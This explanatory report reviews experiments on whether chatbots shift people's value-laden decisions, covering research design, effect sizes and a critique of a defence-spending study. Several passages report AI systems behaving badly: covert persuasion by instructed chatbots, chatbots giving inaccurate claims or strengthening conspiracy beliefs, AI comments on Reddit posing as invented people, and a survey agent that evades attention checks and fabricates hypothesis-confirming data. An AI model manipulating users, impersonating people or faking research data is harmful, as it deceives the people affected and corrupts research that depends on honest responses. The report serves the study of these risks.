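# Whether chatbots shift people's value-laden decisions, including when their values differ from the chatbot's

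## What is a value-laden decision, and what would it mean for a chatbot to shift one?

A value-laden decision is a judgement or choice that depends on what a person considers good, fair or important, and that facts alone do not settle. One example is deciding how much a country should spend on defence. Two people can agree on the size of the military budget and the strength of the country's rivals but still want different sums, because one puts security first and the other would rather spend the money on schools. Many people now discuss such questions with chatbots, programs that use large language models to converse in ordinary language, and a growing number of experiments test whether these conversations change what people decide.

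*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) asked Americans to rate defence spending on an eight-point scale, from a substantial decrease to a substantial increase, before and after talking to a chatbot. Suppose someone answers 6 at first and 5 after the chatbot has argued for cuts. It is hard to tell from the ratings alone what has changed in the person.

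A person who gives a different answer about military spending after talking to a chatbot may have learned that the budget is larger than they thought, which is a change of factual belief. They may have come to view military spending less favourably in general, which is a change of attitude, meaning a person's overall favour or disfavour towards something. They may have come to think it wrong to buy weapons while hospitals go short, which is a change of moral judgement. Or they may have changed only their stated choice, picking 5 on the scale because it seemed a fair reply to a chatbot that had been reasonable for several minutes. None of these changes is yet an action, such as signing a petition, giving money or voting.

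*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, makes a similar distinction using the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could mislead this person about the facts, so that they believe a forest full of endangered species is scrubland. It could pressure them into ranking economic need above nature without misleading them about the facts. Or it could leave their beliefs and priorities unchanged but draft a public comment that doesn't express their view, which they submit because they are short of time.

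A change in someone's beliefs or moral outlook need not change their choices or the policies they support. Choices depend on values as well as beliefs, so a person who learns that the defence budget is huge may be glad of it. Support for a policy depends on what people expect it to do as well as on their moral outlook. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people discuss twenty moral dilemmas with a chatbot that reasoned as a utilitarian, judging acts by their consequences for overall welfare. Participants became more utilitarian, but this did not change their agreement with, or willingness to vote for, any of eleven proposed policies. Lyu and colleagues had expected this, since two people who both judge by consequences can predict different ones. A chatbot that reasoned from moral rules did make people less favourable towards the policies,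 so some shifts in outlook do affect policy views.

The gap between attitude and action is just as wide. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to persuade people to sign real British petitions. The strategies that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that brought in the most signatures. Eight strategies are few for a correlation, but a separate experiment with fifteen conditions also found no link. In an exploratory analysis, attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. Whether a chatbot can influence people who oppose its position may therefore depend on whether opinions or actions are measured.

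### Side, value frame and identity

When a chatbot discusses defence spending, its side is the position it argues for, more spending or less. Its value frame is the set of values its arguments appeal to, such as thrift, peace or security, as distinct from the facts it cites. Its identity is who or what the user takes it to be, such as an impartial machine or the product of a company with known politics. A source cue is information about that identity, such as a party label on the chatbot or a warning that it is biased.

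In everyday politics, arguments for cutting military spending tend to appeal to thrift, and arguments for increasing it tend to appeal to security, but the side and the frame can vary independently. Wise and colleagues instructed one chatbot to argue for a smaller military budget and another to argue for a larger one, and told both to rely on fiscal conservatism without naming it. The first could talk about lower deficits, and the second about protecting essential spending. If thrifty people warm to the first case and reject the second, the appeal to thrift cannot fully explain their reactions. The frame can also vary while the side stays fixed, since a case for cuts can rest on reducing waste or on promoting peace. Psychologists call it moral reframing when someone argues for a position in terms of the values of the people who oppose it.

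A chatbot's perceived identity can also change while its task stays the same. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), Americans talked to ChatGPT, which tried to correct an economic misconception they held. A short message describing the model as biased against the participant's party reduced the correction's persuasive effect by 28 per cent.

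Experimenters usually set the side a chatbot argues for, and often how it frames the issue, through the system prompt, which is a set of hidden instructions that the chatbot receives before the user's first message. A chatbot is steered if these instructions tell it to argue for one side, and unsteered otherwise. An unsteered chatbot may still lean one way on an issue because of its training, but that lean may not change anyone's stance. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it does by keeping the models the same and changing only the system prompt. In three-minute conversations about gun control, immigration, police or taxes, steering increased the models' effect on people's stances by 10.6 percentage points. The unsteered conversations had no detectable effect, and the data ruled out even the smallest effect that the researchers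 had registered in advance as meaningful. Results from steered chatbots therefore do not necessarily apply to ordinary, unsteered ones.

### What counts as a mismatch

There is a value match when the side or values the chatbot argues for agree with the user's own, as measured before the conversation, and a value mismatch when they do not. Whether a user counts as matched can depend on what the researchers measure. Some record party or political label, and some ask for an opinion on the issue itself. Both differ from underlying values, which Sharma and colleagues, following the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, describe as guiding principles that hold across situations and are deeper than a preference about any one case.

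A conservative American voter might dislike deficits and think the Pentagon wastes money. A chatbot that argues for defence cuts conflicts with this voter's political label, because American conservatives tend to favour high defence spending, but it agrees with the voter's opinion on the issue. It also shares the voter's values if it argues that the money is wasted, though it may well not if it argues from pacifism.

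Voters like this are fairly common. Wise and colleagues inferred people's values largely from where they placed themselves between liberal and conservative, yet 15 of the 35 conservatives who talked to their neutral chatbot wanted low defence spending throughout. Aldahoul and colleagues cite classic research in which fewer than one in five voters held ideologically consistent views. An experiment that sorts people by party will therefore put some who already agree with the chatbot into the mismatched group, and their agreement can be mistaken for persuasion. Mismatches of party and of values may also affect persuasion differently. A difference in party can make people distrust the speaker, while a difference in values can leave them unmoved by an argument even when they trust the speaker.

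### How to read an effect

Comparing people's answers before and after a conversation is misleading on its own, because answering a question twice makes people think again, and some would have shifted whatever the chatbot argued. In the experiment by Wise and colleagues, people who talked to the neutral chatbot ended a quarter of a point lower on average. Researchers therefore add a control group that talks to a neutral chatbot, talks about an unrelated topic or has no conversation. The effect is the change in the group that talked to the persuasive chatbot minus the change in the control group.

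Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, supply a worked example, on a question of fact rather than value. People who believed a conspiracy theory about Covid-19 debated it with a chatbot that carried the label "AI". Their confidence in the theory fell by 7.06 points on average, while confidence in the control group rose by 0.82. The effect is the distance between the two changes:

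7.06 + 0.82 = 7.88 points

Whether 7.88 points is a lot depends on how much people vary. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, gives an SD effect, which can be compared across studies that use different scales. Here the changes had standard deviations of 16.65 and 5.77 in the two groups, or about 12.5 combined, so the SD effect is 7.88 divided by 12.5, or 0.63. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Dividing by the standard deviation of people's answers, instead of the standard deviation of their changes, would have given a different figure.

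For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers report percentage points. In the same experiment, 12 per cent of those who debated the chatbot crossed the midpoint of the scale from belief to doubt, against fewer than 1 per cent of the control group. That is a difference of about 11 percentage points, or one extra sceptic for every nine people. The 28 per cent in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment is a proportion of an effect, so it doesn't show how large the whole effect was. Researchers can roughly convert percentage points to standard deviations (SD). The SD of a yes-or-no outcome is at most 50 points, so an effect of 10 points is at least 0.2 SD.

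Subtracting the control group's change does not remove every distortion. Participants may guess that the researcher hopes to see them persuaded and answer accordingly, which is called a demand effect. People facing an insistent chatbot can guess this more easily than people in a control group who chatted about something else.

### Four possible results of a mismatch

Suppose a chatbot is steered to argue for higher defence spending, and that support for higher spending falls by 0.2 points in the control condition, whatever people's views. Among supporters who talk to the chatbot, it rises by 0.4 points, so the effect when their views match the chatbot's is 0.6 points relative to the control condition. The table gives invented figures for a mismatch, where opponents of higher spending talk to the same chatbot.

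| Result among opponents | Change after the steered chatbot | Change in control | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion as strong as under a match | +0.4 | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| Weaker persuasion | +0.1 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| No movement | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Backfire | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

A finding of "no movement" is the easiest to misread. Opponents who heard the case for more spending ended up wanting less, but opponents in the control condition shifted just as far, so the change isn't evidence of backfire. Comparing opponents who heard the case with those who didn't shows whether the chatbot moved them and in which direction. To learn whether the mismatch with the chatbot weakened persuasion, researchers must also test directly whether the effect differs between opponents and supporters. A clear effect in one group and an unclear one in the other do not establish that the two differ.

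Supporters may also have little room to move because the scale stops at 8, which can make a chatbot look better at persuading opponents than supporters. Asking people how persuasive they found the chatbot is also unreliable. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), participants rated chatbots that shared their opinion as more persuasive, but changed their opinion more after talking to chatbots that disagreed with them. The correlations for actual opinion change were weak, at 0.19 and 0.10.

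Backfire is movement away from the side argued for, beyond what the control condition shows. Holding one's position is resistance, although Wise and colleagues counted some people whose rating never moved as cases of backfire. There are good reasons for a strict standard. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2018) formally defined backfire and found none in three large survey experiments, under conditions that should have favoured it. Poor measurement can also create the appearance of backfire. *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, a replication of an earlier backfire finding, used sets of questions because single questions are often unreliable and earlier research had linked them to reports of backfire. The same concern applies to a single rating on an eight-point scale.

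### Why either answer is plausible

People have reasons to resist persuasion on moral questions. Lyu and colleagues point out that moral principles are tied to a person's wider beliefs and sense of how to live. People who suspect a hidden agenda behind an argument tend to treat it as an attack on those principles. A chatbot may also be poorly suited to overcoming this resistance, because moral judgement draws heavily on feeling, which people do not attribute to machines, and because many people distrust advice from an algorithm, especially on moral questions.

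On the other hand, a machine may seem to have no agenda. Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025), in *Receptive to AI*, gave people the same message against their own view of universal healthcare and attributed it to either ChatGPT or a human expert. Readers rated ChatGPT as less biased (4.21 versus 5.06) and less intent on persuading them (5.26 versus 6.54). *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) adds that partisans can look at views they normally avoid without feeling threatened, because there is no real opponent in the conversation.

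That advantage may not hold everywhere. Ballot and colleagues also ran their Covid-19 debates with the chatbot presented as a human, and excluded from the analysis 87 people who doubted that it was one. Among the rest, confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 13.76 points relative to the control group, nearly twice the drop when the chatbot was labeled as an AI. Participants also saw the supposed human as more neutral than the labeled AI. Ballot and colleagues suspect that disappointing experiences and bad press have made people warier of chatbots, especially on matters of their own health.

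## How are these experiments designed and run on crowdsourcing platforms?

Researchers run experiments to test whether chatbots shift people's value-laden decisions. Most recruit paid participants through online crowdsourcing platforms such as Prolific or CloudResearch. For example, a team might test whether a chatbot can change Americans' views on defence spending, and whether the change depends on whether participants share the chatbot's values.

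### An invented experiment, step by step

The team advertises on Prolific, which has about 102,000 active American participants, according to *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a study of legal interpretation on the same platform, paid about $12 an hour. At that rate, a twenty-minute session costs $4 per person before fees. The wording of the advertisement can distort the sample. An advertisement for a debate with an AI about the military will attract people who like arguing or are curious about AI. A blander description, such as "a conversation about a public issue", reduces the problem.

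Next, the team screens out people who cannot take part properly. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults and turned away anyone who failed a short writing test. Screening people before they talk to a chatbot does not bias the comparison, because the chatbot cannot affect who passes. Screening can also catch out-of-date platform profiles. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, recruited only Democrats and Republicans through CloudResearch, asked again about party at the start, and removed ten people who no longer qualified.

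The baseline survey records each person's opinion on defence spending, their party, and how much weight they give to thrift, security and peace. Since single questions are unreliable, Hackenburg and colleagues used three per issue, on a scale from 0 to 100, and then asked people to explain their view in their own words. Asking about values can affect the results, because someone who has just said they value thrift may feel bound to stay consistent when the chatbot brings up the deficit. Asking about values in a separate survey a few days earlier reduces this effect.

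A computer then assigns participants to conditions at random, so that the groups differ only by chance. To limit these chance differences, Kim and colleagues sorted people into blocks by party and trust in AI and randomised within each block. Researchers cannot randomly assign values such as thrift, but they can randomise which side the chatbot takes, so that similar people end up with a chatbot that agrees or disagrees with them. In their second experiment, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*) instead had the chatbot always argue against the participant's earlier view. This design can show whether chatbots persuade opponents, but it cannot show whether a mismatch weakens persuasion, because it has no comparison group whose views matched the chatbot's.

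The system prompts for the two sides should be identical except for the words that say which side to argue. Even then, the chatbot may argue one side harder. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instructed a chatbot to argue for or against a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever an everyday conversation offered an opening. With their first draft of the prompt, the chatbot raised the policy in 8 of 40 test conversations when told to favour it and in 2 of 40 when told to oppose it. They revised the prompt, but in the experiment people assigned the favourable version still averaged 3.0 conversations that mentioned the policy, compared with 1.8 for the other version. When arguing against the policy, the chatbot also tended to concede its benefits first. If one side persuades better in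 such a study, it may be because people heard more of it.

The team therefore has to check what the chatbot did. Chen and colleagues report that their chatbots agreed to carry out the persuasion task in every conversation. Participants may still misread the stance of a chatbot that follows its instructions. When Kim and colleagues asked people which stance their chatbot had taken, only 1,456 of 1,983 passed the check.

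A minimum number of turns ensures that everyone hears some of the argument. Hackenburg and colleagues required two turns and allowed ten. Participants could leave after two with their full fee, yet conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. A higher minimum would guarantee more exposure, but more people would quit or type "ok" until the chat ends. The number of turns is also a poor measure of how much debate took place. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, the median conversation had seven turns, with 68 words from the participant and 614 from the chatbot.

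Participants answer the opinion questions again immediately after the conversation, and a later survey tests whether any change lasted. Kim and colleagues waited at least four weeks and presented the follow-up as an unrelated study, so that people would be less likely to remember and repeat their earlier answers. They reached 82 per cent of the original sample. People who return may differ from those who do not, so researchers compare return rates between conditions.

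Finally, a debriefing tells participants that the chatbot was instructed to argue one side and corrects anything false it told them. These corrections matter because Hackenburg and colleagues rated 19 per cent of their chatbots' factual claims as mostly inaccurate. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that a chatbot strengthened people's belief in conspiracy theories and that later corrections reversed the effect. If a chatbot has changed how someone ranks security against schools, that is harder to undo because there is no fact to correct, and the most the team can do is present the opposing case just as well. Debriefing on the first day may also erase the change that the follow-up is supposed to measure, while waiting leaves people misinformed for a month. Hackenburg and colleagues debriefed at the end of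 the first session.

### What the control group does

The effect depends on what the control group does in the meantime. In the invented figures below, support for the chatbot's side rises by 0.6 points among people who talk to the steered chatbot.

| Control condition | Change in control | Effect | What the effect includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 0 | 0.6 | One-sided argument, thinking about the issue, and chatting with a machine |
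| Conversation about an unrelated topic | +0.1 | 0.5 | One-sided argument and thinking about the issue |
| Neutral chatbot on the same issue | +0.2 | 0.4 | One-sided argument alone |

A neutral chatbot gives the strictest comparison, but neutrality is hard to achieve. People still learn how large the military budget is from a balanced account of it, and that alone may influence them. If so, the comparison understates the effect of a conversation about defence. An unrelated conversation avoids this problem. Velez and colleagues, for example, had their control group chat about impressions of autumn. Chen and colleagues used a video with no political content. In one part of their study, some people saw a blank page instead of a campaign advertisement because of a technical fault, and the researchers added them to the control group.

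Kim and colleagues compared three kinds of chatbot with a fourth, which shared both the participant's party and opinion. They had no separate control group, so the study can show whether the chatbots' effects differed, but not how far any of them moved people compared with having no political conversation.

### Varying the side and the value frame separately

A lazy version of the defence experiment would have one chatbot argue for cuts on grounds of thrift and another argue for increases on grounds of security. If thrifty people moved further towards the first, the team could not tell whether the side or the frame was responsible. A full design needs all four combinations. A chatbot can argue for cuts in the name of security, by saying that bloated programmes weaken the armed forces, and for increases in the name of thrift, by saying that deterrence costs less than war. These invented figures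 give the movement of thrifty people towards the side argued, relative to a control group:

| Side | Thrift frame | Security frame |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Increases | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Switching from the security frame to the thrift frame adds 0.3 whichever side the chatbot takes, and switching from increases to cuts adds 0.2 in either frame. The simpler version, with only the top left and bottom right cells, would show a gap of 0.5 but couldn't separate the effect of the frame from the effect of the chatbot's side.

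Even the full table does not prove that thrift worked because it matched people's values, since arguments from thrift might be better arguments. The team also needs the same four cells for people who care more about security. If the thrift frame adds 0.3 for them as well, matching values does not explain the effect. The frames should also be similar in length and number of facts, or the team will be comparing amounts of information. Kim and colleagues used the same crossed design to separate the effect of a chatbot's party from that of its opinion, which is hard to do in conversations between people because party so often predicts opinion.

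### How results can mislead

Demand effects are difficult to rule out because participants easily notice persuasion. At the end of their study, Velez and colleagues gave some participants an openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot. Their ratings of how hard the chatbot was trying to persuade them were 1.55 SD higher than those of participants who had talked about autumn. A control conversation on an unrelated topic therefore gives both groups a similar task, but participants in the persuasive conversation can still notice its purpose.

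Kim and colleagues argue that this danger is smaller than it looks, because participants could bias a comparison between chatbots only by guessing how the researchers expected the conditions to differ and adjusting their answers to match. They also cite evidence that telling participants an experiment's purpose leaves the results largely unchanged. The first argument is persuasive for their own design, where everyone talked politics with a partisan chatbot, but weaker where only one group talks to a chatbot that plainly pushes for agreement. Researchers can reduce the risk by using a follow-up that appears unrelated, or by measuring choices that cost participants money, such as donations from their own pay.

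Dropout can bias the results when it differs between conditions. Suppose 400 opponents of higher spending talk to a chatbot that argues for it, and 40 of them quit in irritation. The other 360 move towards the chatbot's position by 0.4 points on average, while the quitters would have moved away by 0.6. The true average is (360 × 0.4 − 40 × 0.6) ÷ 400, or 0.3 points, but the measured average is 0.4. This problem is most likely when participants' values differ from the chatbot's, because people enjoy those conversations less. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 1.7 and 3.5 per cent of participants after assignment, with some sign that the losses varied by condition. They repeated the analysis assuming that everyone who left had kept their original opinion, and their main results held. In the example above, that assumption gives 0.36, which is closer to the true 0.3 but still too high.

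Researchers can create the same bias by excluding people for what they did after assignment, such as writing short replies or misjudging the chatbot's stance. The chatbot may have caused that behaviour, so the people who remain are no longer comparable with the control group. Kim and colleagues kept everyone with usable data in their main analysis and restricted only a secondary analysis to the 1,456 who passed the stance check, which gave somewhat larger effects. It is safest to analyse people in the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever they did afterwards. If assignment raises the share who hear the argument by 50 percentage points and the average effect is 0.1 SD, the effect on people who heard it because of their assignment is 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 0.2 SD, provided that assignment affects people only through hearing the argument. Velez and colleagues made this adjustment for participants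 whose chatbot never found an opportunity to make its argument.

Floor and ceiling effects arise when people start too near one end of the scale to move much further, as supporters of a position often do. For their first set of conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues chose ten issues with moderate public support, to leave room for opinions to move in either direction. A finer scale with several questions also helps.

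Regression to the mean is easy to mistake for persuasion. Suppose researchers class anyone who answers 1, 2 or 3 as an opponent. Some of these people usually answer 4 and happened to pick 3 that day. When asked again, they tend to go back to 4, so the opponents' average rises even if the chatbot has no effect. The supporters' average falls for the same reason. If the chatbot argues against each person's first answer, both shifts look like persuasion. Researchers can account for this by sorting a control group by the same first answers and scoring change in the same direction for both groups. Velez and colleagues scored all their participants this way.

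Researchers also code transcripts, for instance by marking where a participant concedes a point. A coder who knows that the participant faced an opposing chatbot may see resistance in a neutral remark. Coders should work without knowing the condition, so they should see only the participant's messages, because the chatbot's would reveal it. Many teams now use a language model as the coder. Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o count the factual claims in each message and checked a sample of 198 messages against two professional fact-checkers. The counts correlated at 0.87. A model that reads the whole transcript can infer the condition too, so agreement with human coders who saw the same text does not rule out a shared bias.

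Researchers can choose among many outcomes, subgroups and exclusions, so they could keep analysing until they found an effect. Preregistration limits this by putting the hypotheses and analyses on public record before the results are in. Plans can still change, but readers can judge the changes if they are disclosed. Velez and colleagues list six departures from their plan, including features they added midway because too few participants were hearing the argument, and a planned second survey they dropped because the first effect was so small. Kim and colleagues label their overall comparison between expected and unexpected pairings of party and opinion as exploratory.

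### How many people it takes

For a comparison between two groups, the standard approximation is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it exists. For d = 0.2, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.04 = 392 people per group, or 784 in all.

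Testing whether a mismatch weakens persuasion takes far more participants. The effects among supporters and opponents are each a difference between two averages, so comparing them involves four averages. Each has its own sampling error, so the 2 in the formula becomes a 4. Detecting a gap of 0.2 SD then takes 784 people in each of four cells, or 3,136 in all, who would be paid about $12,500 at $4 each. If only 82 per cent return for the follow-up, the team must start with about 956 per cell. The real gap is probably smaller than 0.2 SD. If the chatbot moves supporters by 0.3 SD and opponents by 0.2, the gap is 0.1, and the total rises above 12,000 people.

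Adjusting for participants' baseline survey answers reduces the sample size needed. If baseline and later answers correlate at 0.7, the adjustment removes about half of the unexplained variation (0.7² = 0.49), so the experiment needs about 200 participants per group instead of 392. Most of the experiments described here make this adjustment.

With 35 people per group and no adjustment, a study reliably detects only differences of about 0.67 SD or more. If the true effect is 0.2 SD, the study has about a 13 per cent chance of detecting it. It would also exaggerate any effect it did find, because a difference must reach about 0.47 SD to be significant, which is more than twice the true effect. A null result from such a study is almost no evidence about whether a small effect exists.

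### Whether the answers come from people, and from which people

These designs depend on the participants being human. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that completed surveys by itself and passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 standard attention checks. The agent could also infer a researcher's hypothesis and supply data that confirmed it, an automated form of demand effect.

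Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) objected in *Reply to Westwood* that an AI agent's ability to complete a survey does not show that agents are doing so on real platforms, where an account needs a credible identity and history. They also argued that people asking a chatbot for help with an answer are a separate problem from agents working alone. One of these critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

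Two studies disagree about how often AI agents take part in online surveys, but both found that the rate varies widely between platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a 2026 study that flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies, but around 16 per cent of 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Prolific funded that study and supplied the detection tool, which Westwood notes outsiders cannot examine. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* used different tests on seven platforms and found failure rates from 6 to 41 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent among people tested in person.

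Estimates of how often participants use AI for help have varied just as much. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found AI use in under 10 per cent of responses on Prolific and over 80 per cent on Mechanical Turk, in surveys with 250 participants altogether. Sehgal and colleagues have the best evidence because they observed use directly. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all at least weekly users, to 712,930 study submissions. Although 68 per cent of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at some point, it contributed to only 1 per cent of submissions, and 5 per cent of the workers accounted for 64 per cent of those submissions. The 1 per cent figure excludes other chatbots, which most of these workers also used.

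AI help with 1 per cent of responses is too little to distort most experiments. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which AI help with 10 per cent of responses reduced an effect from 0.40 SD to 0.36 SD. But 55 per cent of the assisted submissions involved attitudes, preferences or other personal responses, so the problem extends to value-laden questions. More than half involved ratings, choices or exact answers, which Prolific's detector for AI-written text does not cover. AI help was also more likely in longer and better-paid tasks. A chatbot debate is long and requires a lot of typing, so AI help may be more common there than average. If a participant pastes the chatbot's arguments into ChatGPT and submits its replies, the debate is between two chatbots. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes. Measures such as blocking copy and paste reduced AI use in their surveys but did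 not necessarily improve the answers. A video question may catch AI agents. *Generative Gap Filling* cites one that 98 per cent of Prolific respondents passed, compared with 17 per cent of AI agents.

Even genuine participants are an unusual group. About 63 per cent of the 2,500 Prolific workers whom Sehgal and colleagues surveyed used ChatGPT at least weekly, so these samples probably include few people who avoid chatbots. Velez and colleagues could measure who was missing from their study because they recruited by email from the voter rolls of California, Florida and South Dakota. They invited 4.97 million people, and about 7,100 started the first survey. Republicans made up 31 per cent of registered voters but 17 per cent of those who finished. In Florida, the share of Black voters fell from 12 to 6 per cent. The proportion who had voted in 2022 rose from 48 to 62 per cent.

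Random assignment keeps the comparison fair among people who take part, but it can't show how those who didn't take part would have reacted. This is a serious gap for research on value mismatch, because conservatives who volunteer for a chatbot study may be the ones most open to chatbots. A quota can bring in more conservatives, but they may still be unrepresentative of conservatives in general.

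### Consent and concealment

Telling participants that a chatbot will try to change their minds may put them on guard, so there is a scientific case for not telling them. In April 2025, the moderators of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to dispute them, revealed that University of Zurich researchers had been posting AI-written comments there without telling anyone. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

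According to The Decoder, they posted 1,783 comments over roughly four months and received 137 "deltas", which posters award to comments that changed their view. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reported that, in a draft of the results, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. Deception aside, these results are weak evidence about chatbots' arguments. Posters award deltas publicly after asking to be challenged, and nobody measured their opinions beforehand. The invented life stories also make it impossible to tell how much of the effect came from the arguments and how much from sympathy for the person who seemed to be making them.

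The researchers told the moderators that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The moderators pointed out that they had often helped researchers who asked first.

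The university's ethics committee had reviewed the project, which Ho (2025) reported was about using AI to reduce polarisation in political discussions about values. According to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers*, the committee warned that the Reddit study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its advice was not binding. The university formally warned the lead researcher and at first defended publication, arguing that the risks were minimal and the findings important. The researchers later decided not to publish, and the committee said it would review such studies more strictly.

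The study by Velez and colleagues seems to weaken the claim that secrecy was unavoidable. Their participants did not know that the chatbot was instructed to argue against their views, but they knew that they were talking to an AI in a study, and the consent form warned of possible persuasive information. This consent was weak, because someone who accepts such a warning may not expect eight weeks of quiet argument from an assistant they use to plan trips. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that the warning also limits their findings, because people who expect persuasion may resist it more than ordinary users would.

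## Do value-framed chatbots persuade people who share the values and repel those who do not?

Wise and colleagues make the most direct claim that they do, but the data from their defence-spending experiment support something narrower. In their abstract, posted in November 2025, they conclude that framing alone can change people's choices, without false claims or open partisanship, and that a mismatch of values made some participants reinforce their original preference. The side a chatbot argued for did affect people's ratings, but the experiment cannot show whether the framing contributed. People who faced an opposing chatbot also moved away from its side about as often as people who talked to a neutral one.

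### The defence-spending experiment

Wise and colleagues recruited 514 American adults through CloudResearch in two sessions, on 23 July and 9 September 2024, and screened them for basic knowledge of AI. Participants placed themselves on a seven-point scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative. They rated how much the government should spend on defence and five other areas, including public schools and national security, on the eight-point scale, and explained their view of public spending in their own words. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for lower defence spending, one that argued for higher defence spending, or a neutral one. After at least six exchanges, participants gave their ratings and reasons again. They knew they were talking to a chatbot but not that it might try to persuade them.

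The analysis left out 178 people who lost their connection, stopped short of six exchanges or did not finish the survey. That left 336, of whom 176 were liberals, 57 moderates and 103 conservatives. The average rating for defence spending changed as follows:

| Chatbot | People | Average change | Standard deviation of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 99 | −0.444 | 1.136 |
| Neutral | 123 | −0.252 | 1.135 |
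| Increase | 116 | +0.181 | 1.100 |

Relative to where they started, people who talked to the increase chatbot ended up 0.43 points higher than the neutral group (p = 0.0087), or about 0.39 standard deviations of the changes. Those who talked to the decrease chatbot ended up 0.19 points lower than the neutral group by the same measure, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.41). The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from a reduction of 0.55 points to a rise of 0.16, so the decrease chatbot may have had a moderate effect or none. Wise and colleagues write in their summary that both steered chatbots produced significant shifts compared with the neutral one, but their test supports this only for the increase chatbot.

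More than half of the increase chatbot's 0.43-point effect comes from the fall in the neutral group. The increase group's own rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Comparing the two groups is still the right method if the neutral chatbot was neutral, but a conversation that weighs the military budget against other needs may itself favour cuts. One conservative went from 7 to 5 after talking to the neutral chatbot, and explained that education and public health mattered too. If people who had no conversation would have kept their ratings, the comparison understates the decrease chatbot's effect and overstates the increase chatbot's.

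A direct comparison between the two steered chatbots avoids this problem. Ratings in their groups differed by 0.63 points (p = 0.0002), or about 0.56 SD. This is the experiment's best-supported result, and it shows that people's ratings depended on which side the chatbot took.

The chatbots had no detectable effect on the other five ratings. The decrease chatbot often suggested moving military money into education, yet support for spending on public schools changed by about the same amount in all three groups (p = 0.75). Wise and colleagues see this as evidence that the chatbots' influence was specific to defence. It could also mean that people changed only the rating they had just discussed, without rethinking how they would divide the budget.

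### Whether the framing was responsible

Wise and colleagues' system prompts do not match their description of the experiment as a test of framing, in which every chatbot gave the same facts and only the values differed. Both steered chatbots appealed to fiscal conservatism, but the researchers also instructed one to convince the user to cut the military budget and the other to convince the user to raise it. They instructed the neutral chatbot to avoid persuading the user and to ask balanced questions.

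Each steered chatbot therefore had a value frame, an order to persuade and a side to argue for, while the neutral chatbot had none of these. Any of the three could explain why the increase group differed from the neutral group. Comparing the two steered chatbots does not isolate the frame's effect, because both nominally had the same frame and they argued for opposite sides. To isolate it, the researchers would have needed a chatbot that argued for higher spending without appealing to thrift, or one that appealed to a different value. The paper also mentions a pacifist frame, but neither prompt refers to pacifism, and the authors name fiscal conservatism as the only focal value when discussing the study's limits.

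The chatbots did not argue only from thrift anyway. The decrease chatbot told one conservative that spending military money on education could make the country more competitive, and told another that the money could help pay for border security. Neither proposal would reduce a deficit. The increase chatbot won over a sceptical liberal partly by describing the educational benefits of defence spending. That person may have responded to what seemed like a new fact rather than to a value.

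The facts probably differed too. The prompts contain no figures or other facts about the budget, so the language model had to supply its own, and a model arguing for cuts will choose different facts from one arguing for increases. Wise and colleagues report no check of what the model told people.

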